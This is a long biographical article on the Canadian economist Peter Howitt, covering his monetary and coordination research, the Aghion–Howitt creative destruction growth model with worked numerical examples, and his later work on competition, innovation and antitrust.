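# Peter Howitt: the career of a Canadian macroeconomist and 2025 Nobel laureate

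## Education and macroeconomics at Western Ontario

Peter Howitt, born in Guelph, Ontario, on 31 May 1946, is a Canadian economist who shared the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Peter Howitt*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the prize jointly to Howitt and the French economist Philippe Aghion, for their theory of sustained growth through creative destruction, and the other half to the economic historian Joel Mokyr. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter set out the idea of creative destruction in a 1942 book, describing how new products and methods drive growth by making old ones obsolete. The model that Howitt and Aghion built on it belongs to endogenous growth theory, a family of theories that explain long-run growth by decisions made within the economy, such as spending on research, instead of taking technical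 progress as given.

Howitt began working on growth fairly late in his career. From 1972 to 1996 he taught at the University of Western Ontario (now Western University) in London, Ontario, and for the first fifteen of those years he wrote mostly about money, inflation and unemployment. He turned to growth after meeting Aghion on a visit to MIT. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), he moved to Ohio State University in 1996 and to Brown University in 2000. He has been professor emeritus at Brown since 2013 and an honorary professor at Western since 2015.

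### From wool prices to Keynes

By his own account, Howitt was a poor student in high school. Carl Winger, a family friend, ran a wool brokerage in Guelph that imported wool from South America, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand and sold it to textile mills in Ontario and Quebec. Winger gave the teenager a job after school and at weekends, looking after the samples and answering routine telegrams. In the podcast *They showed how new technology can drive sustained growth*, from Nobel Prize Outreach, Howitt said that Winger was doing the family a favour and that the work probably added nothing to the firm's profit. The prices coming in by teletype kept changing, and Howitt asked why everybody could not agree on one. Winger explained supply and demand, and told him that if he wanted to understand it he should study economics.

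He went to McGill University in Montreal, which required honours students in economics to add a second subject. He chose political science and took his BA in 1968. In his final year he took a course that closely read the original text of John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, the 1936 book which argued that an economy can settle into high unemployment because total spending is too low. He told Sofia Segarra in *The Creatively-Destructive Path to the Nobel* that the course turned him towards macroeconomics, the study of the economy as a whole. He had a job offer from Dominion Textiles, one of Winger's clients and then among the largest corporations in Canada. He told Megan Stacey in *The interview* that he had to choose between that job and the master's programme at Western, and decided he wanted to be an economist.

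Howitt received his MA from Western in 1969. A young assistant professor there, almost certainly Joel Fried, introduced him to the work of Robert Clower at Northwestern University, near Chicago. (The interview with Segarra prints the name as Joel Freed, but Howitt later wrote three papers with Fried.) The introduction led Howitt to Northwestern, where he received his PhD in June 1973 for a thesis called *Studies in the Theory of Monetary Dynamics*.

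Sources differ over who supervised Howitt's dissertation. MDWiki's *Peter Howitt (economist)*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, names the economist John Ledyard but cites no source. The economist David Glasner, who knew Howitt slightly when both were graduate students, writes in the Peter Howitt archive of the blog *Uneasy Money* that Howitt wrote the dissertation under Clower and spent a year at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), because Clower had moved there. *On Peter Howitt's Other Work* also names Clower and dates the move to 1971, two years before the degree. Neither Howitt's CV nor the catalogue record of Howitt's thesis (1973) names a supervisor, so the formal supervisor remains uncertain. Clower is much more likely, since Glasner knew Howitt at the time and almost everything Howitt wrote in the next decade started from Clower's problem. Ledyard may have signed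 the papers at Northwestern after Clower left, but that is a guess.

### Clower's problem

The standard theory of markets, which goes back to the nineteenth-century French economist Léon Walras, shows that there can be a set of prices at which every market balances at once. It explains much less well how an economy gets to those prices. Economists used to fill this gap by imagining an auctioneer who calls out prices, collects everybody's offers, adjusts the prices, and lets nobody trade until all the offers match. Clower asked what happens in an economy without such an auctioneer.

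Buyers and sellers then have to find each other, and the signals between them can fail. Suppose an unemployed worker would buy more bread if she had a wage, and a baker would hire her if he could sell more bread. She cannot spend a wage she has not earned, so the baker sees only weak sales and hires nobody. Both would gain from the deal, but neither can start it. Money is part of the difficulty, because the worker cannot trade her labour directly for bread and must first find someone who will pay cash for it.

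In *Monetary Policy and the Limitations of Economic Knowledge* (2004), Howitt compared the economy to a human anthill, a system that performs tasks none of its members understand. He thought there were two things to explain. One is why an economy like that of the United States is usually within five or ten percent of full employment, without chronic shortages or surpluses, even though people constantly act on mistaken beliefs. The other is what goes wrong when the economy strays further from full employment, as in the 1930s.

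His reading of Keynes follows from this. Unlike most Keynesians, who blamed unemployment on wages that fail to fall, Howitt was more interested in Keynes's less popular argument that falling wages and prices might make a slump worse. People who expect prices to keep falling put off spending, and falling prices raise the real value of debts. If that is right, flexible prices alone will not end a slump, and the economy's stability depends partly on policy.

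Howitt started at Western in 1972, the year the American economist Robert Lucas published the article that began the rational-expectations revolution. In a rational-expectations equilibrium, everyone's forecasts are consistent with the forces at work and with everyone else's forecasts. Howitt objected that this assumes the coordination he wanted to explain. *The Keynesian Recovery and Other Essays* (1990) collects his main papers on the subject, and Glasner, who is sympathetic, concedes that they did nothing to stop Lucas's ideas from taking over. David Laidler, a colleague of Howitt's at Western for two decades, writes in *Peter Howitt – a Keynesian still in Recovery* (2024) that the orthodoxies of the period long overshadowed this work, and that it deserves attention apart from the growth theory.

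### The department at Western

Howitt returned to Western as an assistant professor in 1972, a year before he received his doctorate, when the economics department was expanding fast. He described it to Stacey as full of young people who wanted to do research and knew that anyone who didn't was in the wrong place. The department soon hired two well-known macroeconomists, Michael Parkin and Laidler, who arrived in 1975 according to Western University's *David Laidler*. Howitt says he owes them a lot for their encouragement and for their "very stern criticism" when the younger economists fell short. In 1979 he and Laidler published a critique of recent Canadian monetary policy.

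Howitt taught Stephen Poloz (PhD 1982) and Tiff Macklem (PhD 1989), who both became governors of the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank. Macklem took one of Howitt's classes in 1984 and remembered "a few 'aha' moments" when something impenetrable the day before became clear (Western News, 2025).

In the late 1980s, Howitt wrote several papers with Preston McAfee on how firms and workers spend time and money looking for each other. Their best-known joint paper is "Animal Spirits", published in the *American Economic Review* in June 1992. Keynes used the phrase for the moods that drive investment more than calculation does. Howitt and McAfee built a model in which hiring is more profitable when other firms are hiring too, so expectations of a busy economy or a slack one can each be self-fulfilling. Waves of optimism and pessimism, with no basis in technology or tastes, can then move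 employment up and down. People who learn from experience can come to rely on these moods, because the moods do predict what happens in that economy.

### A fixed interest rate and a growing error

In "Animal Spirits", learning can lead people to a peculiar equilibrium. In his next paper, Howitt described a policy under which learning leads people away from the only equilibrium. He circulated a version at Western in 1990 as *Wicksell's Cumulative Process as Nonconvergence to Rational Expectations*, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the article in August 1992 as *Interest Rate Control and Nonconvergence to Rational Expectations*.

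The underlying idea came from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, and Milton Friedman had revived it in a 1968 address. Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the rate the bank charges minus the inflation people expect. At some neutral real rate, demand matches what the economy can produce. If the real rate is below that, demand is too high and inflation is higher than people expected. If the central bank then holds its own rate fixed, people raise their inflation forecasts, which lowers the real rate further and pushes inflation up again.

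Suppose, for example, that the bank fixes its rate at 4%, the neutral real rate is 2%, and inflation equals expected inflation plus half the gap between the neutral and the actual real rate. If everyone expects 2% inflation, the real rate is 2%, inflation is 2%, and nothing changes. This is the only rational-expectations equilibrium. If people instead expect 2.5%, the real rate falls to 1.5%, half a point below neutral, and inflation is 2.75%. If they take that as their next forecast, the real rate falls to 1.25% and inflation rises to 3.125%. The distance from 2% grows by half in each round. Likewise, an expectation of 1.5% produces inflation of 1.25%, and the economy slides towards deflation.

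Suppose the bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for every point by which expected inflation exceeds 2%. If people expect 2.5%, the bank sets a rate of 4.75%. The real rate is then 2.25%, slightly above neutral, and inflation comes out at 2.375%. People see that their forecast was too high and lower it.

| Round | Rate fixed at 4%: expected inflation | Inflation that follows | Rate rising 1.5 for 1: expected inflation | Inflation that follows |
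|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.75% | 2.5% | 2.375% |
| 2 | 2.75% | 3.125% | 2.375% | 2.28% |
| 3 | 3.125% | 3.69% | 2.28% | 2.21% |
| 4 | 3.69% | 4.53% | 2.21% | 2.16% |

The dividing line is a one-for-one response, at which the real rate stays at 2% whatever people expect, so any forecast comes true and errors never correct themselves. In Howitt's own rule, the bank reacts to actual inflation instead of expected inflation, which changes the figures slightly (2.5% leads to about 2.43%) but not the dividing line.

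Howitt's later and simpler version of the model has two equations. Output relative to capacity is *y* = −σ(*i* − π<sup>e</sup> − *r*\*), where *i* is the bank's rate, π<sup>e</sup> is expected inflation and *r*\* is the neutral real rate. Inflation is π = π<sup>e</sup> + φ*y*. With *i* fixed, the error in people's forecasts is π − π<sup>e</sup> = σφ(π<sup>e</sup> − π\*), where π\* = *i* − *r*\* is the equilibrium rate of inflation. In the example, σφ is one half. Since σ and φ are both positive, if people expect inflation above π\*, actual inflation is higher still. The second equation also links forecast errors to output, so the process that drives inflation away from equilibrium also drives the economy away from full employment.

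Economists already had an answer to this. Howitt recalls that a leading graduate textbook of 1989, by Olivier Blanchard and Stanley Fischer, mentioned Wicksell's process only to dismiss it as a relic that depended on people following a mechanical rule. People whose forecasts kept failing, the thinking went, would try other methods until they found one that worked. Howitt replied that the signal itself is wrong. Someone who has guessed too high gets evidence of having guessed too low, so any method that learns from mistakes will move the guess in the wrong direction. The 1992 article proves this for every learning rule that meets one weak condition, in two different models of the economy, and extends it to policies looser than a strict peg. It does not rule out the equilibrium, since people who understood the whole model, and trusted everyone else to understand it, could still go straight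 to 2%. But people cannot get there by studying past inflation, which seems to be how most would have to try.

Economists now call the remedy the Taylor principle, after the American economist John Taylor, who published a formula for setting interest rates in 1993. In *Peter Howitt's Work Goes Well Beyond Economic Growth Theory* (2025), Steve Ambler reports Josh Hendrickson's argument that it should be called the Howitt principle. Hendrickson has a good case based on the dates. Michael Woodford of Columbia University later proved that the principle is necessary for stable learning in a broad class of newer models, so the result did not depend on Howitt's set-up.

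Howitt came to think that the principle was sometimes too weak. In the 2004 work, he considered people who are unsure how fast the economy's capacity is growing and who forecast growth instead of the level of output. If a slump also does lasting damage to capacity, responding to inflation slightly more than one for one no longer guarantees stability. The central bank must then respond to inflation much more strongly, or respond to growth as well.

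### Advice to the Bank of Canada

Howitt meanwhile wrote about the Bank of Canada's actual policies, mostly for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank. His first book, *Monetary Policy in Transition* (1986), covers 1982 to 1985. The Bank had tried to reduce inflation gradually by slowing money supply growth. Howitt judged that experiment a failure and traced the Bank's shift towards steadying the exchange rate. According to Ambler, he proposed a strategy of "adaptive monetary control", in which a broad measure of money would grow at about the same rate as the economy's capacity and would rarely stray from a narrow band for more than a few months.

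That is very different from the interest-rate rule of 1992, but both address the same danger. Friedman had argued that controlling the money supply gives the economy an anchor that a fixed interest rate does not. The 1992 article shows that a central bank can also use an interest rate safely if it moves the rate far enough. Howitt still seems to think money matters. Ambler, also a fellow of the Institute, says Howitt has urged the Bank for years to pay at least some attention to monetary aggregates. Ambler adds that he and Jeremy Kronick found the surge in money growth in 2020 to be a good predictor of the inflation that followed the pandemic.

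In 1990 Howitt contributed a chapter to an Institute volume on whether Canada should aim for zero inflation. He set out the many costs of inflation that equilibrium models tend to leave out. A model that assumes trade always goes smoothly can hardly account for the confusion that unstable prices cause. Over the next two years he published several more papers on the Bank, including *A Skeptic's Guide to Canadian Monetary Policy* and two on proposals to reform the Bank as part of Canada's constitutional negotiations.

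### Coordination in computer simulations

Clower's problem was hard to put into solvable equations because it concerns what many different people do before they reach an equilibrium. Agent-based computer models offered a way around this difficulty. The programmer gives each simulated person or firm a few simple rules, lets them interact, and checks whether an orderly pattern emerges.

Howitt and Clower's "The Emergence of Economic Organization" (2000) simulates people who produce one good, want another and have no markets to trade in. Some of them open shops, which survive if they attract enough customers to cover their costs. In many runs, without anyone planning it, a network of shops develops that lets almost everyone trade, and one good usually comes to serve as money in all the shops. In a 2008 paper that Ambler quotes, Howitt described coordination in such models as "a possibly emergent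 property of the system itself", whereas rational-expectations theory assumes it from the start.

He then applied the method to a question he had raised in 1990, how much harm inflation does. In a model published in 2016 with Quamrul Ashraf and Boris Gershman, inflation harms the economy by disrupting the shops through which people trade. Trend inflation above 3% hurts the simulated economy substantially, while lowering it below 3% brings very little benefit. The 3% threshold depends on the rules and numbers the three economists gave their model, so it is weak support for any particular inflation target. The mechanism is more useful, because a model in which markets always clear could not have contained it. In 2006 the National Science Foundation had given Howitt $70,721 for an agent-based model of inflation, and after the financial crisis a grant of $375,000 paid for a model of the crisis.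 He published another simulation with Ashraf and Gershman, on banks, in 2017, more than four years after he retired from Brown.

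## The year at MIT and the 1992 growth model

Howitt spent the academic year 1987–88 at MIT on sabbatical from Western, planning to research unemployment. Philippe Aghion had just finished his doctorate at Harvard and was starting at MIT as an assistant professor. Pelletier and Sasseen (2026) write in *Creative Destruction* that the two men had adjacent offices. Howitt told Spain's BBVA Foundation, which later gave them a joint award, that the MIT economist Olivier Blanchard introduced them and suggested they might collaborate. In Brown University's *Q&A with Peter Howitt* (2025), Howitt said that he then abandoned the unemployment project. He added that he had always been easily drawn to new ideas, which was probably not always good for him, but that this time it worked out well.

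Some accounts, including some of Aghion and Howitt's own, say they wrote the model in 1987 and others say 1988, probably because the work ran across both years. Aghion gave the most exact dates in the Nobel Prize Outreach podcast, where he said that they worked on it from December 1987 until February or March 1988 and that Howitt went back to Ontario in April. Aghion likes to point out that he was at MIT only because he had failed an oral examination for the Society of Fellows, a prestigious postdoctoral programme at Harvard.

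Aghion worked in microeconomics, the study of individual firms and markets, and Howitt worked in macroeconomics. Howitt told a student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, that Aghion was mostly the accelerator and he himself was mostly the brake (*Meet Peter Howitt, Brown’s third Nobel laureate*, 2025). In the podcast he described their hours at the blackboard slightly differently. When an approach seemed to be failing, Aghion wanted to try another, while Howitt wanted to push it a little further. Howitt said that Aghion was very often right, but that persistence occasionally paid off.

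Howitt had an unusually productive year at MIT, starting three papers that all came out in leading journals in 1992: the growth paper, "Animal Spirits" and the article on fixed interest rates. He gave much of the credit to the department, where senior people kept their doors open and read visitors' drafts. The growth paper took longest to win acceptance. MIT issued Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1989) as a working paper in May of that year, and *Econometrica* published the final version almost three years later. Howitt told The Brown Daily Herald that the editors needed a lot of persuading to take it seriously.

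### What Solow and Schumpeter had left open

Robert Solow, whose 1956 model dominated growth theory, was also at MIT and won the Nobel prize that autumn. Howitt called Solow's theory their "whipping boy". In 1956 Solow had himself been criticizing the work of Evsey Domar, who was also at MIT.

In Solow's model, people save part of what they produce and turn it into new capital, such as machines and buildings, while some of the old capital wears out. Aghion and Howitt (2023), in *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics*, explain why saving cannot keep raising output for ever. The second machine adds much more output than the tenth. Each new machine therefore adds less to savings than the last, but costs just as much to replace. Eventually savings cover only the replacements, and growth stops.

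Solow accounted for lasting growth by adding technical progress to his model, at a rate he took as given. In 1957 he estimated that technical progress accounted for about seven-eighths of the increase in American output per hour worked between 1909 and 1949. His model therefore did not explain the source of most of that growth.

Schumpeter had offered an explanation in words, but it was awkward to put into equations. Firms do research only if they can profit from it, and under perfect competition the price falls to the cost of production, leaving nothing to pay for the research. A model of innovation therefore needs firms with some monopoly power. Economists had models of such firms racing for patents, but most covered a single industry, with wages and interest rates fixed outside the model.

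Howitt told the BBVA Foundation that he and Aghion adapted models by the French economist Jean Tirole, a specialist in how firms compete, and built them into a model of the whole economy. He also mentioned an influence from his own field, statistical work in the 1980s which found that short-run disturbances to the economy tend to have permanent effects on output. That finding is hard to reconcile with technology that advances smoothly whatever happens, and fits better with growth from separate, unpredictable innovations.

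### How the 1992 model works

The simplest version has a fixed workforce, *L*. Of these workers, *n* do research and the other *L* − *n* each make one unit of a component that goes into everything people consume. Total output is *Y* = *A*(*L* − *n*)<sup>α</sup>, where *A* is productivity and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the returns to extra components diminish. Aghion presented the model in almost this form in his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*.

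Innovations arrive at random. With *n* researchers, they arrive at an average rate of λ*n* a year, and each one multiplies *A* by γ, a number greater than 1. The innovator patents the improved component and becomes the incumbent, the firm with the best product. The patent stops others from copying the component but not from inventing a better one, so the incumbent's profit lasts only until the next innovation.

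How much profit does the incumbent make? Each component costs one worker's wage, *w*. Given how buyers respond to price, the incumbent earns most by charging 1/α times that cost. A low α therefore means a high mark-up. Annual profit is

π = ((1 − α)/α) *w*(*L* − *n*).

Now take an investor who could earn interest at rate *r* elsewhere. A patent worth *V* has to yield *rV* a year to be worth holding. It brings in π, but there is also a risk, at rate λ*n*, of losing the whole of *V* to a better product. So *rV* = π − λ*nV*, which gives

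*V* = π/(*r* + λ*n*).

The owner discounts future profits at the interest rate plus the rate of creative destruction.

The last step is to work out how many people do research. A worker who leaves the factory for the laboratory gives up *w* and gains a chance, at rate λ a year, of a patent worth *V*. People move until the two pay equally, which happens when *w* = λ*V*. Since the patent will be on the next generation of the component, the profit in *V* is γ times today's. Putting that in and cancelling the wage leaves

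*r* + λ*n* = λγ((1 − α)/α)(*L* − *n*).

This equation determines *n*. Average growth is then λ*n* · ln γ, the frequency of innovations times the (logarithmic) size of each.

In the model, the expectation of more research in the future discourages research now. This is the part of the model closest to Schumpeter. More researchers tomorrow will make today's discovery obsolete sooner. They will also draw workers away from production, which raises wages and leaves the incumbent with less to sell. The first effect alone is large. At 5% interest, a patent that earns $100 a year forever is worth $2,000. If a better product arrives every fifteen years on average, the patent is worth about $860, and if one arrives every seven or eight years, about $545.

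In extreme cases this can stop growth altogether. If people expect so much research after the next innovation that its profits would be small and short-lived, nobody tries to make that innovation. The 1992 article calls this a no-growth trap.

In the model, the innovator is always an outsider. An incumbent with a patent worth *V* would gain only γ*V* − *V* by inventing the next component, because it would be replacing its own product. An outsider would gain the full γ*V*. If γ is 1.09, the incumbent's gain is about a twelfth of the outsider's, so the incumbent does no research, and an outsider eventually replaces it.

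### A worked example

Let *L* = 1, so that *n* is the share of the workforce in research. Let *r* = 0.05, λ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and γ = 1.09. The incumbent then charges 25% more than its costs, and each innovation raises productivity by 9%. The research condition becomes

0.05 + 0.5*n* = 0.13625(1 − *n*),

so *n* is about 0.136. Innovations arrive at a rate of 0.068 a year, or one every fifteen years or so, and growth averages 0.5 × 0.136 × 0.086, which is about 0.6% a year.

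If α is 0.7, the mark-up rises to 43%. Research becomes more profitable, so *n* rises to about 0.25 and growth to about 1.1%. Market power speeds growth in the model, as Schumpeter thought it would. Aghion and Howitt later traced this result to the assumption that only outsiders innovate. An outsider starts with no profit, so anything that reduces the profit from winning weakens the incentive to try. They eventually found that competition can increase innovation when incumbents also do research.

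These figures are only an illustration. No country has close to 14% of its workers in research, and output in a real economy does not stay flat for fifteen years and then jump by 9%. A real economy has many industries that improve at different, random times, so the jumps largely average out. Nobel Prize Outreach's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes a similar contrast in the data. Growth in countries such as Britain and Sweden has been remarkably steady for two centuries, yet more than a tenth of American companies go out of business every year and about as many start up. Many of those firms fail for reasons unrelated to new technology, so the turnover is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

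Even in the one-component version, the jumps solve the problem that Howitt brought from macroeconomics. In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, a revised working paper, Aghion and Howitt (1990) show that the logarithm of national output follows a random walk with drift. Output tends to rise, but a lucky or unlucky run of discoveries moves it off its earlier trend permanently.

In other respects the model is surprising for Howitt to have written. He had gone to MIT to study unemployment, but the model has none, since anyone displaced by an innovation finds work at once. He had also spent years objecting to rational-expectations theories, yet the whole argument depends on people correctly foreseeing how much research others will do after the next discovery. He seems to have been willing to assume rational expectations when explaining growth, though not when explaining slumps.

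### Too little research or too much

Does the market do the right amount of research? Suppose a planner chooses *n* to make the discounted value of all future output as large as possible. Average productivity grows at rate λ*n*(γ − 1), so the planner maximises (*L* − *n*)<sup>α</sup>/(*r* − λ*n*(γ − 1)). The best choice, if it is above zero, satisfies

*r* − λ*n*(γ − 1) = λ(γ − 1)(1/α)(*L* − *n*).

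This has the same shape as the market's condition, with three changes:

| | Market | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | *r* + λ*n* | *r* − λ*n*(γ − 1) |
| Gain for each unit of wages in production | (1 − α)/α | 1/α |
| Size of the improvement | γ | γ − 1 |

The first two effects lead the market to do too little research. An innovator earns profit only until a better product appears, but every later innovator builds on the knowledge. The planner counts that lasting benefit and so discounts the value of an innovation less than the innovator does. Buyers also gain more from a better component than the incumbent can collect in profit.

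The third change works the other way. When a new firm takes over, it earns the whole profit on the improved component, most of which the old incumbent was already earning. Society gains only the improvement. Economists call this business stealing. In the example, the innovator's calculation includes 1.09, while the planner's includes 0.09. The 1990 working paper put most weight on this effect and on the danger of too much growth. The published article is more balanced and concludes that growth can be too slow or too fast.

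The value of γ can decide whether moving workers into research is worthwhile. If an economy with nobody in research permanently moves 1% of its workforce into laboratories, and α = 0.8, output immediately falls by about 0.8%. With γ = 1.09, productivity then grows by an average of 0.045% a year, which at 5% interest is worth a permanent gain in output of about 0.9%, so the move is worthwhile. With γ = 1.05, the extra growth is worth only about 0.5%, so the move is a mistake.

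| Case | Market's *n* | Growth under the market | Planner's *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8, γ = 1.09 | 0.136 | 0.6% | 0.56 |
| α = 0.7, γ = 1.09 | 0.25 | 1.1% | 0.74 |
| α = 0.8, γ = 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.3% | 0 |

The market employs nearly the same number of people in research whether innovations are 9% or 5%, because the innovator takes over the incumbent's profit either way. The planner would assign more than half the workforce to research at 9% and nobody at 5%. Even so, the planner's choice raises the discounted value of output over the market's by only about 3% in the first case and about 4% in the second.

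These figures assume that a displaced firm closes for good. With improvements this small, it could stay open and sell the old component at cost, a situation the 1992 article treats separately. In the first case, the new incumbent would then have to keep its mark-up to about 11%, and research would fall to about 2% of the workforce. In the last case, there would be no research, and so no excess.

The market can do too much research even without the shortcut. In an example with innovations of 42%, a price of twice the cost (α = 0.5) and much less productive researchers (λ = 0.05), the improvement is now large enough that the old firm cannot compete. The market still puts about 17% of workers into research, while the planner would put in none.

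The policy implications depend on numbers that the theory does not supply. Nobel Prize Outreach notes that the balance varies between markets and over time, so the model can be used to support a research subsidy in one case and oppose it in another. The earlier view was that innovators only create benefits that others enjoy for free, which implied that governments should always encourage more research.

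### The rival models

Aghion and Howitt were not alone. Three other well-known models of growth through deliberate research reached print before theirs.

In Paul Romer's "Endogenous Technological Change" (1990), for which he later shared a Nobel prize, firms invent new kinds of component, and growth comes from the increasing number of varieties. Romer explained why research needs monopoly profits and why ideas, which any number of people can use at once, allow growth to continue. But in his model new designs never make old ones obsolete, and the market always does too little research.

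Paul Segerstrom, T. C. A. Anant and Elias Dinopoulos included obsolescence in "A Schumpeterian Model of the Product Life Cycle" (1990), in which firms race to improve one product after another and each winner displaces the previous leader. The improvements arrive at predictable times, and the three economists were mainly interested in trade between rich and poor countries. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's "Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth" (1991) has many products, each of which improves at random, so the economy as a whole grows smoothly. Grossman and Helpman cited Aghion and Howitt's working paper, and they too found that the market might do too much research or too little.

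Nobel Prize Outreach calls the 1992 model the first macroeconomic model of creative destruction in general equilibrium, in which production, research, saving and finance must all balance together. That is hard to defend by publication date, since Segerstrom, Anant and Dinopoulos published such a model in 1990. It is more reasonable if it refers to the work of 1987–88, but several people were clearly close to the same idea.

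Aghion and Howitt's version stood out for making the threat of replacement central. The term λ*n*, which measures growth, also enters every innovator's discount rate, so faster progress weakens the incentive to innovate. The model combined this with random innovation and a full account of business stealing, yet it could be solved in a few lines, so other economists could easily change one assumption and see what happened. The economist Ufuk Akcigit, who has worked in this tradition and often with Aghion, argues in *Creative destruction in economic growth* that such ideas moved innovation from the edge of growth economics to its centre.

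The 1992 model also shared a weakness with the models of Romer and of Grossman and Helpman. In the research condition, a larger *L* means more researchers and permanently faster growth, but rich countries had increased their research effort for decades without growing faster.

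## Ohio State, Brown and the work that extended the model

The economist Charles Jones published this objection in 1995, and Howitt answered it four years later from Ohio State University, where he had moved in 1996 as a chaired professor. He also stayed active in his old field, editing the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* from 1997 to 2000.

In 2000 he moved again, to Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. He told Brown University that he expected distinguished colleagues and good students there. Aghion had an offer from Harvard, about an hour's drive away. After working from different continents, the two could now meet every week. Aghion stayed at Harvard until 2015, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Alum Wins Economics Nobel Prize*.

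Howitt became Lyn Crost Professor of Social Sciences in 2001. In its announcement of the Nobel prize, Brown University (2025) counted more than 40 articles since his arrival at Brown, several with graduate students. Stelios Michalopoulos, now a professor at Brown, recalls in Brown University's *Brown's newest Nobel laureate* (2025) working as a research assistant on a paper by Howitt, Aghion and David Mayer-Foulkes. In that paper, published in 2005, the three economists argue that a poor country will eventually grow as fast as the technological leaders if its financial system is good enough at funding innovators, but that a country below some critical level of financial development will keep falling further behind.

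Howitt retired from Brown in 2012 or 2013. His CV and The Canadian Encyclopedia give 2012 as the last year of his professorship and 2013 as his first as emeritus, while Brown and Western News give 2013 as the year he retired. These dates probably describe one change of status around the turn of the year. He told Segarra that Brown had encouraged him to retire early and that he had been working 80-hour weeks. In the Nobel Prize Outreach podcast he also mentioned a small heart attack, which he attributed to the stress of keeping up with younger people. He thought that few economists make major contributions to mathematical theory in their seventies. He continued teaching for a while, including a graduate course with Michalopoulos in 2013, and Western made him an honorary professor in 2015.

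### The books of 1998 and 2009

Aghion and Howitt wrote two books together. *Endogenous Growth Theory* (1998), written for graduate students and other economists, extends the 1992 model to cover topics such as trade, education, pollution, business cycles and the way firms organise research. It also adds capital, such as machines and buildings. Saving then affects long-run growth, because more capital makes innovation more profitable.

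The book also returns to Howitt's old subject, unemployment. Faster growth has two opposite effects on jobs, and either can be larger. It makes a new job more valuable to the firm, since the returns will keep rising, so firms create more jobs. But if growth comes from new products that displace old ones, each job also ends sooner, and more people are looking for work at any moment.

*The Economics of Growth* (2009) covers similar ground with simpler mathematics. Howitt told Segarra it was an attempt at an undergraduate version. It first sets out the main growth models, including Solow's and Romer's, and then applies them to finance, competition, education, trade and the environment. The 1998 book came with problems and solutions, and both books have served as course texts. David Weil, a growth economist at Brown, says in the university's collection of tributes that the Aghion–Howitt model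 is now a standard tool in the field, used on questions from patents to environmental policy. Howitt thought that none of his later work with Aghion surpassed their original paper.

### Competition as a reason to innovate

In the 1992 model, market power speeds growth, but studies of British firms in the 1990s by Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found that more competitive industries innovated more. Aghion and Howitt recall considering whether to discard the model. They kept it but dropped the assumption that only outsiders innovate. An established firm earns profits before it innovates, and competition can reduce those profits as well as the profits from innovating.

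In an industry with two firms, a firm that is one step ahead might earn 10 while the laggard earns nothing. If the firms are level, each might earn 4 when competition is weak and 1 when it is strong. Stronger competition therefore raises the reward for pulling ahead from 6 to 9, which is the escape-competition effect. It also lowers the laggard's reward for catching up from 4 to 1, so the laggard tries less hard, as in the 1992 model.

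The total depends on the number of level industries, which competition also changes. Suppose that each year a firm has a 1% chance of innovating for every unit it stands to gain, that a laggard has a further 8% chance of catching up by copying, and that a leader already one step ahead does not try to go further. In the long run, the number of industries in which a firm pulls ahead must equal the number in which a laggard catches up. This gives the figures below, with competition getting stronger down the table from the first row, where level rivals collude perfectly and split the 10.

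| Profit of each level rival | Yearly chance that one pulls ahead | Yearly chance that a laggard catches up | Industries that are level | Advances by new leaders, per 100 industries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 57% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 12% | 12% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 2.5 | 15% | 10.5% | 41% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 18% | 9% | 33% | 6.0 |
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 29% | 5.7 |

As competition increases, innovation rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. When competition is weak, firms in most industries have similar technology, and a little more competition pushes them to innovate. When competition is already strong, one firm soon gets ahead and stays there, because its rival has little to gain from catching up.

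The hump is shallow here and depends on the 8% chance of copying. With no copying, more competition reduces innovation all the way down the table, while if laggards have a 20% chance of copying each year, more competition increases it all the way down. The theory can therefore fit an inverted U, a falling line or a rising one, and finding out which applies to a particular economy requires data.

### What the British data showed

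Howitt and four other economists carried out the main test in *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005). They followed 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, with a low margin meaning strong competition.

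Successful innovation usually raises a firm's margins, which makes margins an awkward measure of competition. The five economists therefore used changes in competition that came from outside the industries, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and investigations by the British monopolies commission. The inverted U remained, with a peak at a margin of about 5% of sales, near the middle of the sample. The data also supported the predictions that leaders would be further ahead of followers in more competitive industries and that the curve would be steeper where firms were closer together in technology.

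Later studies have given the curve less support. José Correa (2012) re-examined the same British data and found a break in the early 1980s, when the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals. Before the break, competition and innovation rose together, and afterwards there was no clear relationship. Aamir Hashmi (2013) studied American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship, which he could explain within the theory if American rivals were further apart in technology than British ones. Correa and Carmine Ornaghi (2014) also used American data but found a positive relationship. The economist Noah Smith describes the evidence as mixed in his Noahpinion article *A Nobel for thinking about long-term growth*.

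The prediction about different kinds of firm seems better supported. In a 2009 study with Aghion, Blundell, Griffith and Susanne Prantl, Howitt examined how established firms in Britain responded when foreign firms opened new plants there. Firms close to the technological frontier innovated more, and those far behind did not. This result suggests that competition matters more in rich countries, where more firms are near the frontier.

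Another study with Aghion and Prantl (2015) found that competition and patent protection work better together. Competition lowers what a firm earns if it stands still, and a patent raises what it earns if it innovates, so both increase the firm's gain from innovating. However, Howitt told the BBVA Foundation that strong patents matter less for countries that are catching up, which rely on copying and adapting existing technology.

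### Dominant firms and antitrust policy

Schumpeter concluded that governments should be reluctant to break up monopolies, but Howitt draws nearly the opposite lesson. He told Brown that if an industry is hard to enter, its leaders can enjoy a "nice, quiet life" and need not innovate. He believes the escape-competition effect is usually the more important of the two and that the United States and other industrial countries should enforce antitrust law more vigorously.

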